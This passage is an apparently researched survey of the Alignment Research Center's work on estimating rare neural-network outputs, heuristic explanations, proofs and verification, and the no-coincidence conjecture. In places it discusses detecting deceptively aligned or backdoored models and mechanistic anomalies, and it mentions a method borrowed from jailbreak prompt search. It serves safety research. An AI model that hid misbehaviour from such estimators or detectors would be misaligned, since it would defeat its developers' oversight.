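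E_c[ ( G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)] )² ] ≤ ε² E_c[ Var_x[M_θ(c, x)] ].

If the context c has 300 bits, there are about 10^90 possible contexts, so a table of answers would be far too long to count as an explanation. The explanation has to contain something that helps with almost any context.

The error only has to be small on average over contexts c. A context could be a program that the network runs, and an explanation written before anyone chose the program could not describe its structure. Requiring accuracy for every c would therefore mean analysing the most difficult programs without advice.

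ARC asks only that the estimator at least match sampling, because the principle covers every θ, including networks with almost no structure. It hopes that such an estimator would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the principle, which would still hold if the estimator only matched sampling on every network.

The conjecture is also broad enough to imply that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. ARC points out that a single estimator for all time-limited programs would establish the principle for every architecture, since such programs can simulate any network.

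### Rare outputs in small language models

ARC began its experiments on rare behaviour before it formulated the principle. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token (word-piece) is independent of the others. They then tried to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as most likely to come next.

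"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured with 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) model runs. Each method got only about 2^16 (65,536) runs, so ordinary sampling would usually return zero.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model gives the output exactly when a certain word comes first, which happens once in a million inputs. Researchers could put that word first in half of their test inputs. They would then count each occurrence of the output as 0.000002 instead of 1, because inputs starting with that word are 500,000 times more common in the test than in the original distribution. Half the test inputs would produce the output,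 so the average would be one in a million, which is the true probability.

The token-by-token method raises the probability of tokens that seem to favour the target output. It treats each position separately, so it can miss an output that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. The random-walk method (Metropolis–Hastings) changes one token at a time and tends to move towards whole inputs that favour the target. Wu and Hilton adapted this second method from a technique for finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training.

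The other two methods don't need to find any input that produces the rare output. Quadratic logit decomposition records the model's final activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations. The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the target would have the highest score.

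The table shows each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A factor of 5 means estimates are typically five times too high or too low. The constant guess, which is the same for every token in a distribution, represents ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
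| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models. The token-by-token method got worse as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even the random-walk method's typical error on the four-layer model ranged from a factor of 2.7 on one distribution to 10.5 on another. These figures slightly understate every method's error, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula that they fitted to the other tokens' true probabilities.

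Quadratic logit decomposition improved with many more samples, but its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling. This suggests that the two parts of the activations were not independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also notes that removing correlations doesn't make activations independent, and finds that the method therefore tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

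Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like this one because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour. For the rarest outputs, according to the 2026 paper, it often finds none and returns zero. Importance sampling would fail completely on a model that computed a cryptographic hash of its input, because nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash. The probability of that hash is still easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them, so only an estimate that needs no examples could help with behaviour that nobody can trigger.

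The experiment fell far short of that goal. It covered single tokens, which developers could filter out, whereas a catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions. Quadratic logit decomposition also isn't mechanistic, because it relies on samples of the model's activations.

### Half-spaces and other random products

The first problem that ARC solved under the principle starts with k random directions in n-dimensional space. The task is to estimate how often another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. This is equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros.

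If the k directions were all at right angles, the answer would be 1/2^k. Other angles change the answer, so for two directions 60 degrees apart it is 1/3 instead of 1/4. ARC's algorithm takes the directions one at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the product of all the conditions so far. The time limit determines how complicated the polynomial can be. In 100 dimensions, the time for 10,000 samples allows terms that multiply two coordinates, and the time for a million samples allows terms that multiply three.

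The same approach works for other averages of random products. *Competing with sampling* reports that ARC also used it to estimate the permanent of a matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, and how often a random logical formula is true. ARC had no general solution for directions that favour some parts of the space, and no solution at all for directions chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Networks with random weights

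ARC's strongest published results concern networks with several layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each network's weights are random, but the algorithm receives them and estimates that network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

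The algorithm uses cumulant propagation, which passes averages, covariances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is small, typically around 1/√n for layers of n neurons, so the algorithm can drop terms that involve high powers of it. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm needs a correction for terms in which the same neuron appears repeatedly. Without this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

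The researchers compared the algorithm with sampling on networks with 256 neurons per layer, allowing each method the same number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling, so sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as much computing to match them. With four hidden layers, the advantage shrank to a factor of between 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked correlations among four neurons. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

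Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach a given small error as n grows. The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial to its total, though they expect the result to extend to ReLU and most other activation functions. The algorithm becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. They conjecture that when it tracks correlations among up to K neurons, its squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, with K = 4, doubling the depth would make the squared error 16 times larger. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the estimate has to be extremely accurate.

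The advantage in arithmetic also doesn't yet mean faster results, because operations that make up a small fraction of the total take most of the running time in the current code. The researchers expect to be able to fix this.

The results for rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. The researchers made each neuron in the last hidden layer output 1 when its total was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average became a probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computing as it takes to run 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was still below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried until the probability fell to about one in 57 million.

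Unlike the tests on language models, this is a clear success for an estimate that uses no samples. But the networks are far simpler than language models, and the rare event is only an unusually large total at one neuron, which doesn't resemble a deliberately hidden backdoor.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's public contest with AIcrowd, which opened in May 2026, poses the same problem. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the failure on deep networks as a reason for the contest, and says that ARC was "very confident" that others could improve its methods. Contestants submit a program that estimates the average output of each neuron in a network's last layer from the network's weights. They can use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely.

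AIcrowd ranks programs by their squared error and gives a bonus for using less than the full computing budget. The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide and eight layers deep. Phase 1, which began in June, increased the depth to 32 layers. Phase 2 uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In both phases, the budget would allow about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

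There is no final result yet. The organisers had planned to announce one on 1 October 2026, but Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October. They will then rank each team's chosen program on networks that nobody has seen.

The entries that contestants have described so far don't clearly support ARC's expectation. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a Phase 1 score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference on 50 public networks, partly because of the bonus for saving computation. This entry runs every network on the same set of inputs, chosen to give the exact average of any polynomial up to the fifth degree. The inputs don't depend on the network's weights, so the method is closer to sampling than to an explanation.

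*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 entry, combines an estimate from covariance propagation, weighted at 75%, with one from sampling, weighted at 25%. It reports a score about 25% better than its baseline on 100 public networks. Mixing helps when two methods make different errors, so the result suggests that this version of covariance propagation misses something that sampling can still capture.

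These entries may not be typical of the best ones. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions had better scores than their own, nearly all without a published description. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers separate prizes for ideas, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. If a sampling method wins on score, that will count against ARC's view of which methods work best at these sizes, but it won't disprove the principle, which concerns what is possible.

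### From random weights to trained ones

The results on random networks test only part of the principle because they don't involve an explanation. In the formal statement, the random weights are the context c, and there are no other weights for π to explain. The algorithm succeeds by relying on properties typical of random weights, but training selects atypical ones.

In a wide random network, correlations among many neurons are usually weak, so the algorithm can ignore them. But training could create a network that depends on those correlations, as in the earlier example of two coin flips and their product.

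Because the algorithm's estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers can train a network to lower its estimated error without running it on any examples. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. The method worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. Simpler methods have also had some success with trained networks. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues used covariance propagation to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

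ARC's most developed attempt to handle trained weights uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into this layer are random, but the weights from it to the single output can take any values, including trained ones. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the most important correlations may involve many neurons at once.

ARC instead approximates the network's output, before the final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. It arranges the coefficients in tables, one for terms with a single input, one for pairs, one for triples and so on. The average final output then depends on an infinite sum whose terms each combine several of these tables.

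The tables serve as the explanation. They are short enough to meet the limit on length if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator is competing with. ARC believes an algorithm could also build them up while the network trains. The infinite sum was still unsolved in November 2025. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can approximate it by brute force within the time allowed. For a layer that is merely large, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to find and add up the terms that matter. Even a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm is likely to be complicated.

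ARC has only a general plan for networks in which every layer is trained. ARC would treat the weights as a structured part selected by training plus a random part that existing methods can handle. Wu and colleagues expect that finding the structured part will require access to the training process.

Random recurrent networks can be harder to estimate than random MLPs. They reuse the same weights at every step, so correlations can build up in ways that are very unlikely in an MLP, and they can in principle carry out any computation. ARC thinks that matching sampling on them might be major progress towards the full principle.

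### Inputs from the real world

All these results assume that the inputs follow a known mathematical distribution. Nobody can deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people will ask for homework help, so here too ARC would learn about the world from data. The rule against trusting samples would apply only to the model.

In the simplest version, the inputs are single numbers from a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown average. Suppose the variance is 1, the true average is 0, and the model fails whenever the input is above 3, which happens 0.135% of the time. Counting failures among 1,000 real inputs gives an estimate with a typical error of about 86% of the true rate. If we instead use the same 1,000 inputs only to estimate the curve's average, then calculate how much of the curve lies above 3, the typical error falls to about 10%.

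This works because the shape of the curve is known. Rare failures depend on the ends of the curve, where there are few data to check that shape. If the real distribution had more extreme inputs than a bell curve, the calculation could be badly wrong, and 1,000 inputs might not reveal the error. For real prompts, ARC suggests using a generative model, which turns random noise into realistic inputs. An estimator could treat the generator and the model under study as one network whose input is noise. It would then have to analyse both, and its accuracy would be limited by how well the generator imitates real prompts.

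Estimating the probability of a catastrophe may also require a distribution of inputs broader than normal use. To detect deceptive alignment, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give every input that could occur in deployment at least a tiny probability. The model's misbehaviour would then slightly raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, even if no test ever triggered it. But the distribution would also contain a vast number of strange inputs on which a harmless model might do something bad by accident. They therefore say that catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that a model could not cause one by accident.

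## From a heuristic explanation to a proof

A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong without warning, because its independence assumptions may be false. A proof doesn't have this weakness, but so far proofs have given loose bounds even for tiny networks. A heuristic explanation might help someone write a better proof, depending on what the proof is meant to establish.

### What a proof could establish

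One possible claim is a lower bound on average performance, such as the 95.3% that the cubic proof gives for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Another is a statement about every input in a set, which is the usual aim of *formal verification*. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the general form. If f is the network, X is a set of inputs and ψ is a property of the output, the claim is

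for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

Verification software searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property, and proves the claim by showing that none exists. For an image classifier, X is often the set of images that differ from a known image by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the property is that the network gives them all the same label.

X can also describe a physical situation. ACAS Xu is a system that advises drones on how to avoid collisions. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) consider the claim that one of the ACAS Xu networks reports "no conflict" for every combination of distance, angles and speeds within certain ranges. A verification program took about 31 minutes to check this claim directly.

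A statement about every input in a set also gives a bound on the average. If a network is right on every input in a set that makes up 90% of the distribution, its accuracy is at least 90%. The reverse doesn't hold, because a network with at least 90% accuracy can still fail on any particular input. An estimate such as "the accuracy is about 99.99%" rules nothing out, though it may be much closer to the true accuracy than a proved bound.

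Running the network on a single input already proves what the output is, apart from rounding error. In the vault example, the run shows that the predicted video contains the diamond, so a further proof about the output would add nothing. The run also produces every activation, but it doesn't show which ones matter or whether the output arose for the usual reason. A proof can therefore help detect anomalies only if it covers the mechanism as well as the output.

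### Why worst-case bounds are so loose

A proof can fail even when a network works well. Suppose, for example, that an explanation covers most of the network's computation, and the right answer leads by 5 points in the explained part. The unexplained part consists of 10,000 error terms, each equal to +0.01 or −0.01.

In the worst case, all the errors have the same sign and total 100, far more than the lead of 5, so the proof fails. If the signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 in size. The errors would overturn the right answer on only about one input in 3.5 million, so a heuristic estimate would justify confidence that the network is accurate.

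The heuristic estimate relies heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.01, their typical total would be about 10, and they would overturn the answer on about 31% of inputs. Sampling would quickly reveal such a common failure, but it could miss correlations that appear only on rare inputs.

Between these extremes, someone could prove only that each error averages zero and that no two are correlated. The total then has a variance of 1, so by Chebyshev's inequality its size reaches 5 on at most 1/25 of inputs. This proves an accuracy of at least 96%, whatever relationships exist among three or more errors. But there are about 50 million pairs to check, and the result is only a bound on the average.

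### An estimate beside the proved bounds

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, estimated the performance of a network that picks the largest of ten numbers between 1 and 64. The network has the same basic design as those in the cubic proof. Wu measured *soft accuracy*, the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, on inputs with ten different numbers.

The estimator treats each possible largest number separately. It multiplies the network's matrices together once, so that it can look up exactly how strongly one number attends to another. It then represents the distribution of each quantity by ten values: the average of the lowest tenth, the average of the next tenth, and so on. To combine two quantities, it assumes they are independent, combines all 100 pairs of values, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten. It uses this method to calculate how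 the network divides its attention, then the score of each possible answer, and finally the probability of the right one. The calculation takes about three seconds.

| Method | Numbers in the input | Quantity | Result | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic proof | 4 | Accuracy | At least 95.3% | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 10 | Accuracy | At least 91.4% | – |
| Wu's estimate | 10 | Soft accuracy | 99.992% | 99.990% |

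The measures and inputs differ, so the comparison is rough. The close match is also weak evidence of the estimator's accuracy, since an estimator that returned 100% for every network would have been off by only 0.01 percentage points here.

In his other, more informative experiment, Wu made 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every weight, and found that his estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten values per distribution consistently lowered the estimates, so the coarse approximation may explain part of the error. The independence assumptions may also contribute. For example, the estimator doesn't account for larger numbers getting more attention when it calculates how attention affects the scores, which could lead it to underestimate the strongest wrong answers.

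The direction of the error matters for safety because an estimate that is too high makes a network look more reliable than it is, which a valid lower bound cannot do. Wu also strongly suspects that his argument uses more bits of surprise than the network's size justifies.

### The dispute over large networks

ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. It argues that a proof must cover every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question.

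One of its examples is an image network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds into a later curve detector. Researchers can reasonably conclude from the weights between the two that the first helps the second detect curves. But to prove anything about the later neuron, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the signal. For a heuristic explanation, they can assume there is no such neuron until someone finds one.

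Mathematicians have the same difficulty proving that something has no structure. If the digits of π behave like random digits, a tenth of them are zeros, but nobody has proved this. ARC gives similar examples from cryptographic hash functions and how a gas spreads across a room.

π is an imperfect comparison because it has infinitely many digits. If a network has finitely many possible inputs, checking them all could in principle settle any claim about it, so the question is whether a proof can be short enough to be practical. Hash functions are a closer comparison because they can also have finitely many inputs and still be far too complicated to check in full.

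People pursue guarantees because a test covers only one input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* considers such testing fundamentally insufficient for systems such as self-driving vehicles, aircraft software and medical diagnosis. Gross and colleagues argue that formally verifying increasingly large models will require compact proofs. Louis Jaburi presented their approach in a seminar series on Guaranteed Safe AI, a research effort that seeks high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees.

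Proofs also have an advantage when nobody can read the explanation, because neither mistakes nor selective arguments can push a proved bound above the true accuracy. Developers could train the network to follow its explanation more closely, which would reduce the errors a proof has to bound.

The disagreement is largely about whether researchers can shrink the unexplained part of a network faster than networks grow. The evidence so far favours ARC, because the cubic proof's bounds get looser with longer inputs, and the crosscoder proofs give no useful bound for a whole language model of 33 million parameters. But these proofs are early attempts on networks that nobody trained to be easy to verify.

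### Using an explanation to plan a proof

People could use a heuristic explanation to find the structure a proof should use. In the example with 10,000 errors, suppose that, according to the explanation, 9,600 of them come in pairs that always cancel. Once someone proves this, only 400 errors remain. Their worst possible total is 4, which is less than the lead of 5, so the proof succeeds for every input. The explanation's independence assumptions also show what is left to bound.

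Wu's estimate and the cubic proof show what it takes to replace such assumptions. ARC says the estimate very roughly mirrors the proof, but approximates the errors instead of bounding them.

| Part of the calculation | Wu's estimate | Cubic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the smaller numbers | Treats them as independent draws | Uses a theorem to reduce mixed numbers to repeated ones |
| Order of the numbers | Averages over positions | Tries the two worst orders |
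| Position's small effect on the scores | Uses its distribution | Uses its worst value |
| Last number's direct effect on the scores | Treats it as independent of the rest | Bounds its worst effect separately |

Each replacement makes the result more certain and usually looser.

In the work on ACAS Xu, a guess led to a faster proof. Gopinath and colleagues recorded which neurons were active on a large set of inputs. They then used a *decision tree*, which learns simple rules from examples, to find a pattern in the network's fifth layer that seemed to guarantee the output "no conflict".

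This let them split the 31-minute proof into two parts. One shows that every input in the set produces the pattern, and the other shows that the pattern always leads to "no conflict". Together they took seven minutes. The original pattern was too loose to prove, so the researchers had to tighten it by constraining 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The pattern came from data and is not a heuristic explanation in ARC's sense. But the example shows that an unproved guess about a mechanism can shorten a proof without making the result less certain.

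### Proving that an estimator is usually accurate

Another approach is to prove that an estimator is accurate on average over many networks, instead of proving something about one network. The matching sampling principle has this form when the weights are random, and ARC's researchers have proved a result of this kind for wide random networks.

For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center has proposed a "train and explain" version of the principle. A second algorithm would follow the training run and build an explanation in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. On average over the random choices in training, the estimator's squared error would have to be no worse than sampling's.

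The estimator wouldn't need to verify the explanation. ARC gives the example of a training process that tries many candidate networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm can detect and record this, but it may have no short argument that the estimator could check. Under the proposed guarantee, the estimator can use the report without checking it, because its accuracy depends on how the explaining algorithm works. ARC says a version with verifiable explanations would need to allow the estimator more time, by a factor of the network's size.

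A guarantee about average error still allows large errors on some networks. Suppose the average squared error over networks is 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of one percentage point. Then at most 1% of networks can have an error above ten percentage points, but the proof doesn't show whether a particular network is one of them.

Sampling's guarantee is stronger in that its expected error has the same formula for any fixed network, even one that an attacker designed, because the randomness comes from the inputs the tester draws. A guarantee that averages over networks applies only if the network comes from the process described in the proof, so the explaining algorithm would have to follow the actual training run, including any tampering.

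### Checking conditions on each input

A proof could also cover only inputs that meet certain conditions inside the network, while a detector flags the rest. Researchers have tried something similar with *activation patterns*, which specify which neurons must be on (positive) or off (zero).

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate these patterns with a small network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its neurons are

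p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), followed by

r = ReLU(0.5p − 0.2q) and s = ReLU(−0.5p + 0.1q).

The network chooses class 1 when r is greater than s. If p is on and q is off, r equals 0.5p, which is positive, and s is zero, so the network must choose class 1. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs, including (1, −1).

The input (1, 0) also leads to class 1, but p and q are both on, so the proof doesn't cover it and a detector would flag it. Dropping the condition on q would not work, because (4, 3) also turns both neurons on and leads to the other class. A pattern in the next layer, with r on and s off, covers every input in class 1. If all directions are equally likely, it covers about 44% of inputs, compared with 25% for the first pattern. But the broader pattern doesn't distinguish the two ways of reaching class 1, which an anomaly detector needs to do.

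Verified activation patterns can cover inputs that ordinary verification can't. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, studied networks that recognise handwritten digits. A new image of a digit is often further from the nearest training image than an altered copy that fools the network is from its original. Proofs about the immediate surroundings of training images therefore covered none of the test images, while a verified activation pattern covered up to 84%.

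Their method includes a neuron in a digit's pattern if it is in the same state on at least a chosen share of the training images of that digit. Lowering this share adds more neurons, which makes the pattern stricter. Adding up their results for the 10,000 test images gives these totals:

| Required share | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
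| 100% | 97.5% | 208 |
| 99% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 95% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0 |

A detector that flagged every unmatched image would raise many false alarms at the stricter settings. A proof also wouldn't make it correct for an image to match another digit's pattern, since the proof covers only what the network outputs. For example, one verified pattern for the digit 1 covers an image whose official label is 7.

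In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the coverage by removing neurons that a proof doesn't need. In one ACAS Xu scenario, this raised the verified share of the "weak left" region from 26% to 32%. For VGG-19, a much larger image network, they could estimate which neurons mattered, but verification was impractical.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns rules about a network's activations, tries to prove them with a verification program, and labels the network's behaviour on new inputs as correct, incorrect or uncertain. But the labelling can use rules that haven't been proved, and the proofs cover only the range of values seen in the training data.

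The tool proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the rule concerns a final layer with ten neurons, apparently one for each digit, so it nearly restates the output. A rule about the 32 neurons in the layer before was much harder to prove. In 20 minutes, the tool could rule out only six of the nine wrong answers for images matching a pattern for the digit 2.

Results on a larger model show the danger of relying on unproved rules. The researchers took 263,168 activations per image from CLIP, which matches images to captions, and looked for rules that predict when CLIP classifies an image correctly. One rule was right on every training image it matched, but on only 67% of the test images it matched. The reported percentages imply that CLIP classified about 67% of all the test images correctly, so the rule did no better than predicting that CLIP is always correct.

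None of these papers uses heuristic explanations, but the approach suggests a way to combine them with proofs. In the example with 10,000 errors, a detector could check two conditions on each input: that the right answer leads by at least 5 in the explained part, and that the errors total less than 5 in size. Arithmetic proves that the network gives the right answer on every input that meets both. The proof doesn't need to assume that the errors are independent, because the detector measures them directly.

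The heuristic explanation would instead predict the number of false alarms. If the errors are independent and the lead is always at least 5, the detector would flag only about one ordinary input in 1.7 million. It would also flag a mechanistic anomaly on which the right answer trails by 3 in the explained part but gains 8 from the errors.

This would work only if the explanation could separate the explained part from the errors on a single input. Wu lists applying his estimator to a single input as an open question, and says that an answer would allow experiments on anomaly detection. The method would also miss an attack that acts through the explained part, such as a fake diamond that appears on camera in the normal way.

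## Whether explanations exist and can be found

ARC's plan requires that a network's behaviour has an explanation and that someone can find it with a feasible amount of effort. An explanation can exist without being feasible to find. For example, the prime factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number mentioned earlier, would fit on a page, and anyone with a computer could check them in a moment, but nobody has found them.

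### Gowers's principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects explanations to exist because of the no-coincidence principle, which holds that whenever "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* says that Timothy Gowers proposed the principle to explain why mathematicians are often confident about statements that nobody has proved. For example, they believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If 3 turned out to make up 11%, they would expect someone to find out why, even if the reason fell short of a proof.

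Chebyshev's bias is an apparent coincidence with a known reason. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Among the primes up to a given number, slightly more usually leave remainder 3 than remainder 1. Below 100, for example, 13 leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this bias, but they can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

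The principle doesn't require a reason for every coincidence. Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, points out that some should happen by chance. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possible coincidences, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur. The principle requires a reason only if such coincidences happen much more often than that.

Christiano's main evidence for the principle is the record of mathematics and physics. In *Returning to ARC*, he imagines trying to predict the results of computer experiments, such as simulated billiard balls or a program that searches for solutions to logic problems. The first estimate may be badly wrong. For example, a search expected to succeed 1% of the time might succeed 99% of the time. But he says that in essentially every case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their calculations to agree with the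 results. He thinks machine learning systems differ from these only in being far more complex.

This record may be less reassuring than it seems, because mathematicians can choose problems they have some hope of understanding, whereas training selects networks for performance. Matolcsi finds the principle dubious but accepts that it could be true.

### A conjecture about reversible circuits

This principle is hard to argue about because it is so informal, so in 2025 ARC proposed a precise version for reversible logic circuits. A circuit is *reversible* if each gate turns different inputs into different outputs, which means the whole circuit can be run backwards. ARC considers reversible circuits C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

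The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- If C has property P, some π makes V output 1, and the length of this π is polynomial in C's size.
- If C is a random reversible circuit, there is a 99% chance that no π of polynomial length makes V output 1.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. To make a random circuit, ARC suggests using n² layers of n gates, connecting the layers at random, and choosing each gate at random from the 40,320 reversible gates with three inputs.

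Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 should. If the outputs were independent, the chance that none did would be about e^(−1024), which is less than 1 in 10^444. For general n, the chance is about e^(−2^n).

Some circuits do have the property. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, has it because any input ending in ten zeros produces an output ending in ten ones. A description of this reason could serve as π. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has a π that V accepts, but hardly any random circuits do.

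V can make mistakes, so it is more like a checker of heuristic arguments than a proof verifier. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits with no apparent pattern. There are then only 2^n cases, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of ending in n zeros, so the circuit has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every circuit that has P. If nothing else distinguishes the circuits of this kind that have P from those that don't, V must accept all of them because their first n bits don't change, and it will be wrong about most of them. This is allowed because random circuits almost never leave their first n bits unchanged.

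ARC tried two other versions first. In one, the coincidence was that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. But V could succeed without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs, and many random circuits have a constant output anyway. In the other, the coincidence was that a circuit with 2n inputs and n outputs never outputs all zeros. Sampling no longer worked, but too many random circuits still had constant outputs. ARC chose reversible circuits because researchers believe that random ones behave like random rearrangements of their inputs.

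### What would refute the conjecture

To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every polynomial-time V either rejects some circuit with property P whatever advice it is given, or accepts more than 1% of random circuits when given suitable advice.

This would be extremely hard because it is linked to the question of whether NP = coNP. If the two are equal, then whenever a logical formula has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. The link comes from turning any ordinary circuit with n input bits and one output bit into a reversible circuit on 3n bits. The reversible circuit runs the ordinary one on its first n bits, then flips its last n bits if the result is 0 and changes nothing if the result is 1. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when the ordinary circuit outputs 1, so the reversible circuit has property P exactly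 when the ordinary circuit never outputs 1.

A verifier that never accepted a circuit without property P would therefore imply NP = coNP. Few computer scientists expect this to be true, but nobody has disproved it. If random circuits rarely have property P, then NP = coNP would make ARC's conjecture true, and refuting the conjecture would prove NP ≠ coNP, which is a famous open problem. A refutation that depends on some other unproved assumption is more realistic.

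A proof of the conjecture seems just as remote. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Researchers might still find a specific V that very probably works.

The conjecture could also fail to capture the principle. Hilton says ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had property P, since the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. If someone found a sampling trick that made the conjecture trivially true, ARC would want to revise it. If the conjecture were false for a deeper reason, ARC might stop believing that neural networks have explanations and change its research direction.

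Progress so far is conditional. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so the share of random circuits that can fool the verifier could be far below 1%. The proof starts from a slightly weaker form of the conjecture, which counts only random circuits without property P. The extra accuracy probably requires more computation. If there are 2^m circuits of a given size, an error rate below 1/2^m means there are no errors, so reaching this rate in polynomial time would imply NP = coNP.

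This result gives critics more ways to try to refute the conjecture, without making it more likely to be true. If the extra assumption holds, refuting one of the stronger versions would also refute the original.

Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't establish that neural networks have usable explanations. The conjecture concerns one property of one kind of circuit, and V might accept advice π that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. The conjecture also gives no method for finding π.

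### Structure hidden in finished weights

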